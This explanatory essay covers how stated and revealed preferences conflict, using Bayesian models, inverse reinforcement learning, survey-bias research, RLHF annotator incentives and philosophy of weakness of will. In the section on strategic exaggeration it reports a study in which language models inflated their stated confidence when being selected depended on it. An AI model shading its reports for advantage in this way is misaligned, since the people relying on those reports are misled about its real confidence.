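# Inferring human preferences when words and choices conflict

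## What does it mean to infer a preference from words or from choices?

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from evidence, usually what they say or do. Economists use it to predict demand and to judge whether a policy leaves people better off. Engineers use it to give a machine a goal that nobody knows how to write down. But people's words and choices often conflict. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast, the healthy option, but almost always eats cake. An algorithm may confidently conclude that she prefers toast if it learns from her words, or cake if it learns from her meals.

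The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. "Alice prefers toast to cake" describes how Alice ranks the two, without implying that toast is better for her health or for anyone else. Her stated preference is what she says she wants in a survey, an instruction, a rating or conversation. Her revealed preference is what an observer infers from her choices that she prefers.

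The idea of revealed preference comes from economics. Early theorists of consumer choice explained demand by utility, which they took to be a quantity of felt pleasure. Their successors in the 1930s kept only the ranking of options from better to worse. In *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands attributes these changes partly to a wish to base the theory on something more observable. In a 1938 article in *Economica*, Paul Samuelson complained that even the most modern theory still showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept", and he proposed to define preferences by choices, without referring to mental states.

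Most economists did not follow him that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If preferring cake just means choosing it, then Alice prefers cake and there is nothing left to infer. Nobody could ever choose what they do not prefer. On the looser reading, choices are evidence of a preference that is separate from them, and that evidence can mislead.

### Rewards, priors and likelihoods

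To give the problem to an algorithm, we have to express preferences as numbers. A reward function assigns each outcome a score, higher for outcomes the person wants more, and an artificial agent can then act to maximize that score. One candidate reward function for Alice assigns 2 to toast and 1 to cake, and another assigns 1 to toast and 2 to cake.

Bayes' rule tells an observer how to divide belief between the candidates. The observer starts with a prior, which is the probability they give each candidate before seeing any evidence. For each candidate they then ask how probable the evidence would be if that candidate were the true one, and this number is the likelihood. They multiply prior by likelihood and rescale the results so that they add up to one, which gives the posterior, the probability of each candidate in the light of the evidence:

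$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{reward}) \times P(\text{reward})$$

Two observers with different priors will usually come to agree as evidence accumulates, provided neither ruled anything out at the start. But the likelihood contains the human model, the assumption that links what Alice wants to what she says or does. If the observers disagree about that model, they can watch her eat for years and disagree more and more about what she wants.

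### The Boltzmann rule

The simplest human model assumes that Alice always takes whatever she values most. Samuelson's theory is equally strict. In Hands's summary, someone who chooses A when B is available would choose B only if A were not available. Choosing toast over cake even once therefore refutes the hypothesis that Alice prefers cake, and one choice of cake over toast refutes the opposite hypothesis. As a result, no strict preference fits someone who takes cake nine times out of ten and toast the other time.

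Researchers therefore often use a softer rule. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{k\,v(a)}}{\sum_b e^{k\,v(b)}}$$

Here $v(a)$ is the value of option $a$, the sum runs over all the options, and $k$ measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Suppose Alice values cake at 2 and toast at 1, and that $k$ is 1. Then $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, so she takes cake with probability 7.39/10.11, or about 73 per cent. With $k$ at 3 the probability is 95 per cent, and with $k$ at 0 it is 50 per cent. The probability depends only on the difference between the two values, multiplied by $k$, so values of 102 and 101 would give the same predictions as 2 and 1.

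An observer can now use the rule to infer Alice's preference from her choices. Suppose they consider only the two candidates above, find them equally probable at first, set $k$ to 1, and see Alice eat cake at nine meals out of ten and toast at the other. Each slice of cake multiplies the odds in favour of "cake 2, toast 1" by 0.731/0.269, or about 2.72, and each plate of toast divides the odds by the same amount. The plate of toast cancels one slice of cake, leaving eight multiplications and odds of about 3,000 to 1 that Alice prefers cake.

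Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the rule for a person who settles for good enough. Of all the ways of choosing whose average reward comes within a given distance of the best, the rule is the one that requires the fewest further assumptions. Economists reach the same formula by assuming that the person always takes the best option, but that its value includes passing influences the observer cannot see, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. On that account, Alice wanted toast on the day she ate it. Some machine-learning work treats the same variation as error, so the toast was a mistake. Both accounts give the same formula and the same predictions for a single choice between two dishes, so the formula cannot settle whether a person's unusual choices are mistakes.

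### Inverse reinforcement learning

Most behaviour is a chain of choices in which each one changes what is possible next. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over such a chain. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the reverse problem, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A typical algorithm guesses a reward function, computes how a person with those rewards would behave, compares that with the observed behaviour, adjusts the guess and repeats. The Boltzmann rule also applies here, provided the value of an action includes the rewards it leads to later as well as the immediate one. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that IRL roughly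 corresponds to revealed preference in economics and psychology.

The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. So the method works at scale, at least where people's choices are a fair guide to what they want from a journey.

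Even with perfect data and a correct human model, behaviour rarely singles out one reward function, which Ng and Russell called a key issue. A reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal, and so explains none of it. In a subtler example from Rawat and Rust, setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it always fits the record perfectly. But in a chain of choices, that number combines what the person gets now with what they expect to get later, and it may predict badly once circumstances change. A good fit to past behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the inferred reward is the person's own.

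### Speech needs a human model too

Inferring a preference from words also requires assumptions about the speaker, even when Alice has said what she wants. To infer her preference from "I want avocado toast", a listener needs to know how likely she would be to say this if she wanted toast, and how likely if she wanted cake. These probabilities form a likelihood, which contains a human model just as the Boltzmann rule does.

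Jeon and colleagues make the parallel exact by treating speech as a kind of choice, where the options are all the things the person could have said. A robot can't look up the reward of a sentence such as "Do not go over the water", so they add an assumption called a grounding function, which links each sentence to the courses of action that fit it. The speaker then picks a sentence by the Boltzmann rule, favouring sentences whose matching actions bring high reward. Applied to Alice, this assumes that she says "toast" because she would like to receive toast, as if she were placing an order.

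Answers to comparison questions are modelled in much the same way. When a person judges which of two pieces of machine behaviour is better, the answer is usually modelled with the Bradley-Terry model, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) calls prevalent. For two options, this is the Boltzmann rule with $k$ set to 1. It allows for errors by the judge, but only errors that become rarer as the difference in value between the options grows.

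A listener assumes that Alice is sincere, much as an observer of her meals assumes that her choices are near-optimal. The listener can also assume a degree of sincerity, for example that Alice names her true favourite 95 per cent of the time. One statement in favour of toast then gives odds of 19 to 1 that she prefers it, and three statements give $19^3$, or about 6,900 to 1, provided each statement is independent of the others. If Alice is repeating herself in front of the same friends, the second and third statements add very little.

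Inferring a preference from a choice also relies on a hidden assumption about what the person was choosing between. Jeon and colleagues warn that an observer who guesses at the options may guess wrong. If the café had run out of avocados, they couldn't infer from Alice's choice of cake whether she prefers it to avocado toast.

### Noise and misspecification

People sometimes misspeak or pick up the wrong plate, and any sensible model of human behavior allows for this. Random errors of the kind the model allows for largely average out over many observations. If Alice values cake 1 point above toast and chooses by the Boltzmann rule with $k$ at 1, an observer who knows the rule can estimate that difference from the share of meals at which she takes cake. The typical error in the estimate is about 0.2 points after a hundred meals and about 0.02 after ten thousand.

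Misspecification is different. Skalse and Abate define it by imagining a learner with unlimited data. A true process $g$ turns the person's reward function into the behaviour that the learner sees, and the learner assumes a process $f$. It settles on whatever reward function would have produced the same behaviour if $f$ were right. If $f$ and $g$ differ, the human model is misspecified. If the human model leaves something open, such as the size of $k$, it allows a range of processes and is misspecified when the true one is not among them.

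Suppose now that Alice, on reflection, values toast at 2 and cake at 1, but that seeing the cake at the counter adds 3 to its pull without making her enjoy eating it any more. She now chooses cake with probability 88 per cent. An observer whose model leaves out temptation will conclude that she values cake 2 points above toast, when she actually values it 1 point below. As the observer sees more meals, the estimate converges on the wrong number and the observer becomes more confident in it. The meals cannot reveal the error, because an Alice who simply liked cake better by 2 points would choose in exactly the same way.

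Some researchers try to build such departures into the human model, or to learn them from data, but they usually leave something out. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points to several such methods, all of which assume that the person's way of choosing stays fixed over time, so none covers someone who is still finding out what they like. Skalse and Abate think a human model free of misspecification will never be realistic, except perhaps in narrow domains. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they find that even a small error can do a great deal of damage.

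### When both sources are confident

Alice's nine slices of cake in ten meals gave odds of 3,000 to 1 that she prefers cake, but her three sincere-sounding statements gave odds of 6,900 to 1 that she prefers toast. If she has one fixed preference, at least one of these conclusions is badly wrong.

When two sources support conflicting conclusions about one fixed preference, each with high confidence, at least one human model is almost certainly wrong. If Alice really prefers toast and the model of choice is right, the chance that she would eat cake at exactly nine meals out of ten is about 1 in 19,000. If she really prefers cake and the model of speech is right, the chance that she would name toast three times running is 1 in 8,000. Anyone who keeps both models has to accept one of these coincidences. Anyone who thought beforehand that there was even a one per cent chance that Alice talks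 to please her friends or eats against her better judgement has a far more probable explanation. The argument depends on the high confidence of both conclusions. If Alice had mentioned toast once and eaten cake twice, her words would favour toast by 19 to 1 and her choices would favour cake by about 7 to 1, and an ordinary slip could account for the difference.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why Alice says "toast" but takes the cake. She may have said "toast" only to impress her friends. That would be misreporting, which means stating a preference one does not have, whether on purpose or through self-deception, and the model of her speech would be wrong. Or she may want to eat healthily but take the cake in moments of weakness. That would be akrasia, which means acting intentionally against one's own judgement of what would be best, and the model of her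 choices would be wrong. Both could be true of the same person. Because the conflict doesn't show which model is wrong, their method spreads belief over a wider range of reward functions rather than choosing between the explanations.

Another way to resolve the conflict is to drop the assumption that Alice has a fixed preference. She may rank toast above cake when she plans her week and cake above toast when she stands at the counter, with no further ranking behind the two. Her words and her meals would then both accurately reflect her preferences, but at different moments. Or she may have no settled ranking at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences: those that reflection would fill in only one way, those that it could fill in several ways, and those that nothing will fill because the person cannot weigh the advantages against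 each other. Some people may be unable to weigh health against pleasure, for example. If Alice has no settled ranking, asking her what she wants might create the preference it was meant to discover.

Preferences can also be circular. The encyclopedia describes someone choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball. In each comparison, she finds the balls of the other two colours equally attractive. No reward function over the boxes can represent these preferences, because the first box would have to score higher than the second, the second higher than the third, and the third higher than the first. An algorithm that searches only among reward functions will therefore return one that misrepresents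 her preferences.

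## Why might what people say differ from what they want?

Suppose Alice has a settled preference for cake but says she wants avocado toast. Her friends may disapprove of cake. She may expect to gain something by saying "toast", or she may have persuaded herself that she is a healthy eater. She may have answered a passing question with the first thing that came to mind, when nothing depended on the answer. She may also struggle to put her taste into words, which matters when people write instructions for AI systems. In each case, a listener who takes her at her word will wrongly conclude that she wants toast, but a remedy for one cause can be useless against another.

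### Social pressure

In 1987 the economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants under perceived public pressure. On his account, people deciding what to say in public weigh their reputation against the discomfort of pretending. The effect on their reputation depends on how many people publicly take each side, because those are the people who will approve of them or blame them. What one person says therefore depends on what others are saying.

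Five friends might all prefer cake but praise toast in company. Two of them would admit to liking cake once one other person had, and the rest would need two, three and four people to go first, so nobody admits it. Then one of the first two stops caring what the others think and admits it. The second follows, then the third, and soon all five say they prefer cake, although nobody's taste has changed. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. It also means that five people praising toast may be little better evidence of what people prefer than one person praising it.

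Social desirability bias is the tendency of survey respondents to give answers that make them look good. To measure it, researchers need to know the true answer. In November 2011 Mississippi held a referendum on whether to declare in its constitution that life begins at conception. A poll the day before found that 44 per cent of likely voters planned to vote "no", but 57.6 per cent of voters did so. The poll had no similar error on the rest of the ballot.

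In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro followed this up with a telephone survey in 19 counties of people whom state records listed as having voted. Asked directly, about 30 per cent said they had voted "no" and 45 per cent said "yes". Most of the rest didn't know or wouldn't say. The official count in those counties was 65.3 per cent "no". Leaving out everyone who gave neither answer raises the survey's "no" share to only 40 per cent, 25 points below the official count. The researchers deliberately picked counties with surprisingly many "no" votes, so the gap is probably larger than usual. Only about 5 per cent of the people they tried to reach took part, so respondents might also have differed from other voters.

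### Asking without exposing the answer

One remedy is to let people answer in private. People give fewer self-flattering answers on a form than to an interviewer, a pattern that *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* treats as well established. A list experiment also hides each person's answer from the researcher.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many of Alice's neighbours prefer cake, and splits them into two groups at random. The first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and the second sees the same three plus "I prefer cake to avocado toast". Each person reports only how many of the statements are true of them. The first group averages 1.5 and the second 1.9. Because the random split makes the groups alike, on average, in everything else, the added statement accounts for the difference of 0.4, so about 40 per cent prefer cake.

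The method assumes that people count honestly and that the extra statement doesn't change how they answer the others. It also fails to protect anyone for whom all four statements are true, because answering "four" reveals that the sensitive one is true. In Mississippi, where the sensitive item was having voted "yes", the averages were 2.106 with the item and 1.544 without it, which implies 56.2 per cent "yes" and 43.8 per cent "no". This estimate is barely better than the one from the direct question. Rosenfeld and her colleagues applied a test from Blair and Imai's *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments* and found signs that the assumptions had failed, though they couldn't tell why.

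Another technique, randomized response, did much better. Each person tossed a coin in private and answered "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted "yes". Of those who answered, 31.5 per cent said "no". Only people with tails could say "no", and about half of all tosses give tails, so doubling the figure gives an estimate that 63 per cent had voted "no". This makes it less likely that the gap came from who picked up the phone, since similar respondents gave a more accurate result when the interviewer couldn't tell how they had voted. But in a check on a practice toss, 65 per cent of those who replied reported heads, rather than the expected half. When Rosenfeld and colleagues allowed for people who had never tossed the coin, their estimate fell to 54.9 per cent, which is still closer to the actual vote than the estimate from the direct question.

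Hiding individual answers, as a list experiment does, makes estimates noisier. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) reports that with 2,000 respondents, a direct question has a typical error of 1.1 percentage points from sampling alone, compared with 4.1 for a list experiment. The list experiment would need 28,000 respondents to be as precise. With 1,000 respondents, it is the better choice only if the direct question is biased by more than 5.5 points.

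The researchers also compared 264 list experiments with direct questions on the same subjects. On average, people overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by 14 points and understated vote buying by 8. The researchers were surprised to find almost no distortion in answers about racial and religious prejudice. Social pressure seems to matter a great deal in some settings and hardly at all in others. These averages assume that list experiments give the right answer, but in Mississippi the simple list estimate closed less than 4 points of a 25-point gap, so the true distortions could be larger.

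### Self-deception

Blair and colleagues name four conditions that must all hold for a sensitive question to bias someone's answer. The person has an audience in mind, believes the audience can learn the answer, believes the audience prefers a particular answer, and expects some bad consequence for giving a different one. The audience can be the person themself. Alice, alone with an anonymous form, may still write "toast" because writing "cake" would mean admitting something she would rather not know. A list experiment doesn't help here, because Alice knows which statements she is counting.

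Voting is the best-documented case where self-image may play a part. In a 1952 American election survey, 74 per cent of respondents said they had voted, while official turnout was 63 per cent. If respondents were trying to impress the interviewer, list experiments should remove much of the excess, because they hide each person's answer from the interviewer. Across ten such experiments, the average estimate of overstatement due to sensitivity was 7 points, but it was so uncertain that the true figure could be zero. Blair and colleagues conclude that most of the error probably comes from faulty memory. But people who had convinced themselves that they voted would produce the same result, since they would give the same answer in private. Wanting to have voted may also be one reason for remembering it wrongly, so self-image and faulty memory are hard to separate even in principle.

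### Questions with nothing at stake

Economists often ask people what they would pay for things that have no market price, such as a clean river. Hypothetical bias is the difference between the amount people say they would pay and the amount they pay when the money is actually collected. Saying "Yes, I'd pay $50" is pleasant and doesn't require the speaker to work out what they would give up.

Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, gathered 83 comparisons from 28 studies that used the same procedure for hypothetical and actual questions. The median ratio of hypothetical to actual value was 1.35, much lower than the two or three that many economists believed, though a few ratios were far higher. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias*, with 462 observations from 87 studies, puts the overstatement at a factor of about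 two. The difference may partly reflect the choice of statistic, because a few huge overstatements raise an average much more than a median. The literature has since grown, and *Understanding hypothetical bias* (2018) draws on 131 studies.

Carson and Groves (2011), in *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, think this framing of the problem is wrong. They call a question consequential if the respondent thinks the answer might influence a decision they care about. If a question is inconsequential, any answer leaves the respondent equally well off, so economic theory makes no prediction about what they will say. Laboratory tests of hypothetical bias mostly compare consequential questions with inconsequential ones. In their view, such tests provide no evidence about surveys that governments and companies use to make decisions. People have a reason to answer those surveys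 in whatever way serves them best, which is sometimes to tell the truth and sometimes to exaggerate.

Suppose a charity asks Alice whether she would give $50 towards a new park. If enough people say yes, the charity will start collecting, and she can decide then what to give. She therefore has reason to say yes even if the park is worth only $10 to her. Once the collection begins, she may give nothing and hope that others pay. Her answer would then overstate the park's value to her and her donation would understate it, so the gap between them wouldn't measure the error in either. Surveys about new consumer products create a similar incentive, because saying "I'd buy it" makes a launch more likely and leaves Alice free not to buy.

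Carson and Groves note that overstatement is well documented in these two situations, as their account predicts. Surveys are more accurate in other situations. Polls taken shortly before referendums predict the votes well on average, and survey valuations correlate closely with valuations based on behaviour and are, if anything, slightly lower. A general tendency to exaggerate would not produce this pattern.

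Their argument is convincing about surveys that feed into decisions. But much of what people say about their preferences affects no decision, and in those cases the usual gap between what they say and what they want remains. The argument also doesn't cover how an audience influences what people say. Few Mississippi voters can have expected to change the referendum's result by misleading a pollster the day before, and none could have changed it by misleading an interviewer afterwards.

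To measure strategic exaggeration, a researcher has to change what a speaker gains from an answer without changing what the speaker knows. This is hard with people but easy with language models. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the same model reported its confidence in a fixed candidate, with fixed evidence, under different announced payoffs. When selection depended on the report, stated confidence was 0.218 higher than under a neutral request. The incentive alone changed the model's reports, although this result doesn't show how much people exaggerate.

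### Incentives for honest answers

A procedure is incentive-compatible if respondents do best by telling the truth. Suppose a café wants to know what avocado toast is worth to Alice. She names the highest price she would pay, and the café draws a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than hers, she buys the toast at the drawn price; otherwise, she goes without. If toast is worth $6 to her and she says $9, she may have to buy it at $8. If she says $4, she may miss the chance to buy it at $5. Saying $6 avoids both mistakes. Economists call this the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure. It works only if Alice understands it, believes the draw is fair, and can actually receive the item.

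Alice can't buy her own public park, so her purchases don't show how much she values one. Carson and Groves show that a single yes-or-no question can work instead. Suppose the city will build the park and tax everyone $20 if enough people say yes. If the park is worth $30 to Alice, she gains by making it more likely, so she says yes. If it is worth $10, she says no. She has no way to exaggerate. This works only if she believes that the tax is compulsory and that her answer counts, and such conditions are often hard to meet. Her answer also shows only whether the park is worth more than $20 to her, so researchers need large samples and many different prices. Adding a third option can give Alice a reason to misstate her preference. If her favourite seems to have little support, she may choose her second favourite to keep out the worst.

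Side incentives can also undermine a procedure that rewards honesty. One condition in the language-model experiment used a proper scoring rule, which pays the most on average when reported confidence matches true confidence. This cut the inflation from 0.218 to 0.070, but 51.6 per cent of eligible agents still reported enough confidence to get selected. Similarly, a payment for honesty will only work on Alice if she values it more than her friends' good opinion.

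### Bayesian truth serum

A proper scoring rule needs a fact to check the report against. Nobody can check Alice's taste directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, among the payment schemes designed for this situation. Each respondent gives their own answer and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. Let $\bar{x}_k$ be the share who actually give answer $k$, $\bar{y}_k$ the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for $k$, and $y_k$ the respondent's own prediction. Someone who gives answer $j$ receives the score

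$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_j}{\bar{y}_j} + \alpha\sum_k \bar{x}_k \ln\frac{y_k}{\bar{x}_k}$$

The first term is positive if the answer is more common than people predicted. The second is a penalty for inaccurate predictions. It is zero for a perfect prediction, and the positive number $\alpha$ sets its weight.

The score favours honesty because people treat their own taste as a clue to other people's. Suppose everyone in Alice's town initially thinks the share of people who prefer cake to toast is equally likely to be three quarters or one quarter. Alice prefers cake, so she raises the probability of the higher share to 3/4 and predicts that 62.5 per cent of people prefer cake. Someone who prefers toast predicts 37.5 per cent. If the true share is three quarters and everyone is honest, the geometric mean of the predictions for cake is about 55 per cent. Cake is then more common than predicted and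 scores $\ln(0.75/0.55)$, or 0.31, while toast scores −0.53. If the true share is one quarter, the two scores swap. Alice thinks the first case is three times as likely, so she expects a score of about 0.10 for saying "cake" and −0.32 for saying "toast".

The calculation assumes that the group is large, that its members share initial beliefs and that each expects the others to be honest. If everyone said the opposite of the truth and expected others to do the same, they would score just as well, so the formula alone can't rule out a coordinated lie. And if Alice has deceived herself about what she prefers, even her sincere answer will be wrong.

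### Feedback on a shared AI system

Developers train many AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, an algorithm fits a reward function to their comparisons, and the developers train the system to score highly on that function. When many people's feedback shapes one system, each person may gain by exaggerating their preferences.

Suppose Alice and Ben share an assistant and rate how detailed its answers should be, from 0 to 10. Alice wants 6 and Ben wants 2. The designer sets the level to the average of their ratings, so honest ratings give 4. If Alice says 10, the average is 6, which is what she wants. Ben can then say 0, which lowers the average to 5. Neither can now do better by changing their own rating. A designer who takes the ratings literally will think Alice and Ben want opposite extremes, when their preferences are only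 4 points apart.

Annotators can also misreport their preferences when comparing responses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that the standard method, without the usual penalty for straying from the original model, picks the response with the highest average win rate against the alternatives, which voting theorists call the Borda winner. An annotator can therefore help their favourite by marking its strongest rival as worse than responses they actually like less. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) gives this implicit Borda count as a reason for annotators to misreport.

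*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) works through a case with two labelers. In everyday terms, one cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. Response A provides half a unit of each, and response B provides three quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. If both labelers report honestly, the total value is 1 for A and 3/4 for B, so an algorithm that maximizes the total chooses A. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the apparent total for A falls to 1/2 and the algorithm chooses B. The value the first labeler gets rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the second's falls from 1/2 to 0. In the worst case, a single labeler can destroy almost all the value of the result by feigning a strong interest in a feature nobody cares about.

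A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method for $k$ labelers can end up with as little as $1/k$ of the best achievable total value to the labelers. They build on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s, which states that with three or more possible winners, the only voting rule nobody can manipulate is one that always follows the same voter. A rule can also prevent manipulation by limiting itself to two options in advance. For example, nine of ten labelers might love a response that the tenth likes almost as much as their own favourite, which is worthless to everyone else. A rule that always follows the tenth labeler would pick that favourite and achieve a total of 1 when nearly 10 was available.

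Restricting the problem and using medians gives a better result. Suppose Chloe joins Alice and Ben and wants a detail level of 5. The median of 6, 2 and 5 is 5, and it stays at 5 if Alice says 10 instead of 6, while the average rises from 4.3 to 5.7. The algorithm estimates each labeler's reward function from that person's comparisons, along with a margin of error. It then takes the median separately for each feature and chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians within those margins. Estimation errors leave some room for manipulation, but the bound on what a labeler can gain shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons they make.

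This works only if the system can adjust each feature independently. The guarantee no longer applies if, for example, more detail always means less warmth. The median taste must also be close to the average for the result to be good for the group as a whole. If a few people care intensely about something and everyone else mildly prefers the opposite, the median and the average stay far apart no matter how many labelers take part.

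*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) treats the system's work as a long series of choices between two responses. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply when there are only two options. A simple vote on each choice is strategyproof because it records only which response a person prefers, so overstating the strength of a preference has no effect. Picking a person at random for each choice and following their preference is strategyproof for the same reason.

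These rules ignore how strongly people feel. If nine people would each gain 1 from a response and a tenth person would lose 100, a majority vote still chooses it. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random selection can lose almost all the achievable welfare in cases like this. When they tested it on people's actual choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems, it lost only a limited fraction of the best total in all four datasets. Some people still ended up worse off than if the system had chosen an option at random, but this also happened under the rule that maximized total welfare.

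They also find that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons without tracking who made them, becomes strategyproof if people always choose the response they prefer and the training questions match those the system will face. This is consistent with the examples from Kleine Buening and colleagues, which concern methods that estimate each person's reward function separately. But real choices are noisy, so someone with a mild preference might pick a response 60 per cent of the time when answering honestly, and could gain influence by picking it every time.

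A system could in principle charge people for their influence, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical. For feedback that continues after release, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) warns that common methods for adjusting each worker's weight assume honest reports, although a worker may misreport to gain influence or pay. All these results concern what people could gain by exaggerating, not how often they do it. A campaign group that cares about a system's political answers has far more reason to exaggerate than an annotator who will never use the system.

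### Misreporting as a likelihood

An observer can build these causes into the human model by treating a statement as a choice with several kinds of payoff. Let $s$ be what Alice says, $r$ her reward function, $a$ the audience and $m$ the process that turns her statement into an outcome. The Boltzmann rule then gives

$$P(s \mid r, a, m) \propto \exp\big(k\,[\,H(s,r) + A(s,a) + R(s,r,m)\,]\big)$$

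Here $H$ is what honesty is worth to her, $A$ is the approval she expects from the audience, and $R$ is how much she values the likely consequences of her statement. If nothing depends on her answer, $R$ is the same for every statement and drops out. If $H$ and $A$ hardly vary either, her answer is close to random. Blair and colleagues' four conditions suggest that $A$ should behave like a product, falling to zero if the audience can't learn the answer or doesn't care about it. *The Interdependence of Determinants for the Strength and Direction of Social Desirability* (2007) similarly argues that a desire for approval, a lack of privacy and a clear idea of the desired answer are all necessary.

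Suppose nothing depends on the answer, $k$ is 1 and honesty is worth 2.94 to Alice. When she is alone, she names her true favourite 95 per cent of the time, so "toast" is evidence of 19 to 1 that she prefers toast. Now suppose her friends are listening, and their approval of "toast" is also worth 2.94. If she prefers cake, the two pressures cancel and she says "toast" half the time. If she prefers toast, she says so 99.7 per cent of the time. "Toast" is now evidence of only 2 to 1. Three such statements, even if independent, give 8 to 1, while a listener who assumed 95 per cent sincerity would calculate 6,900 to 1. But if Alice says "cake" in front of these friends, that is evidence of about 180 to 1 that she prefers cake.

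A listener rarely knows how much Alice values her friends' approval. If she always says "toast" in front of them, she may love toast, or she may love cake and care a great deal about their approval. Hearing her say "toast" in front of them again won't settle which. Asking her in private would help, as would changing what depends on her answer. If she switches to "cake" when her friends leave, the change gives some idea of how much their approval mattered. Self-deception is harder to detect this way because Alice always hears her own answers, even in private.

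## Why might what people choose differ from what they want?

Now suppose Alice sincerely says that she wants avocado toast, but still eats cake. Something other than weakness of will could explain this. She may wrongly believe that the café bakes its cake without sugar. The café may have run out of avocados. Or the waiter may bring cake to everyone who doesn't ask for something else, and Alice keeps meaning to ask.

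Economists have closely studied the gap between what people choose and what they want in retirement saving. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) contrast revealed preferences with what they call normative preferences, which represent a person's actual interests. The two tend to differ in five circumstances: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices that trade the present against the future.

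Four companies changed the default for new employees in their savings plans. When employees had to sign up, 25 to 43 per cent had joined after six months. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86 to 96 per cent were in the plan at that point. If enrolment showed what employees wanted, the new default must have made at least half of the workforce want to save. Some employees may take the default as advice. Others may intend to change it soon but never do, which is close to akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement.

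Complexity also keeps people from acting on what they want. Participation in a plan is 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten extra investment funds it offers. When two firms offered one ready-made combination of contribution and investments to employees who hadn't joined, participation rose by 10 to 22 points, although every earlier option remained open.

False beliefs can lead people to choose things that conflict with what they want. Employees report, on average, that their employer's shares are less risky than a diversified fund, so someone who puts all their savings into those shares may be looking for safety. People have few chances to learn from experience, because they retire only once. Even after the bankruptcies of Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing wiped out their employees' savings, workers at other firms did little to reduce their holdings of their own employer's shares.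 Marketing also distorts choices. Funds that track the same share index charge fees that differ by a factor of about ten, and people still buy the expensive ones.

An observer can't easily separate beliefs from wants by watching. A household that saves little may care little about the future and foresee its medical bills perfectly, or it may care a great deal about the future and underestimate the bills. To find out, the observer could correct the household's forecast and see whether it saves more. The observer could likewise tell Alice how much sugar the cake contains, put the cake and the toast in front of her, and watch again. If she now takes the toast, she didn't choose the cake out of weakness. The case is harder if she knows all this, agrees that toast would be better, and still takes the cake.

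### Can anyone knowingly choose the worse option?

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates holds that nobody who knows or believes another available action is better will continue with the present one. If he is right, Alice must think cake is better at the moment she takes it, and an observer can infer her judgement from her choice.

*Weakness of Will* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) describes a modern version of this view, defended by the philosopher R. M. Hare. Hare held that judgements about what one ought to do are meant to guide action, so they must answer the question "What shall I do?" He thought that only a command to oneself, such as "Let me have the toast", could answer it, and that sincerely accepting a command means obeying it if one can. So if Alice could have had toast but took cake, she did not sincerely judge that she ought to have toast. Hare allowed two explanations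 for apparent exceptions. Alice may have been psychologically unable to resist the cake, or she may have meant by "I ought to have toast" only that most people would say so. In the second case, her words are a kind of misreporting, and a listener who takes them as her own view is misled.

Both things happen, but they don't seem to explain every case. J. L. Austin wrote that "we often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse." He imagined taking two portions of an ice-cream dessert that held exactly one for each person at the table, without snatching at the dish or losing control of himself.

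Aristotle had already objected in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Socrates' view contradicts what everyone can observe. His own explanation relies on the difference between having knowledge and using it. Drunk people still have their knowledge but can't use it properly, and they may recite a proof without following it. Strong appetite puts people in a similar state. Alice knows that she should avoid sweet food and can see that the cake is sweet, but her appetite stops her from putting the two together. When she says "I really shouldn't", she is like the drunk person reciting a proof. Aristotle therefore partly agreed with Socrates, since on this account appetite never defeats knowledge that a person is fully using.

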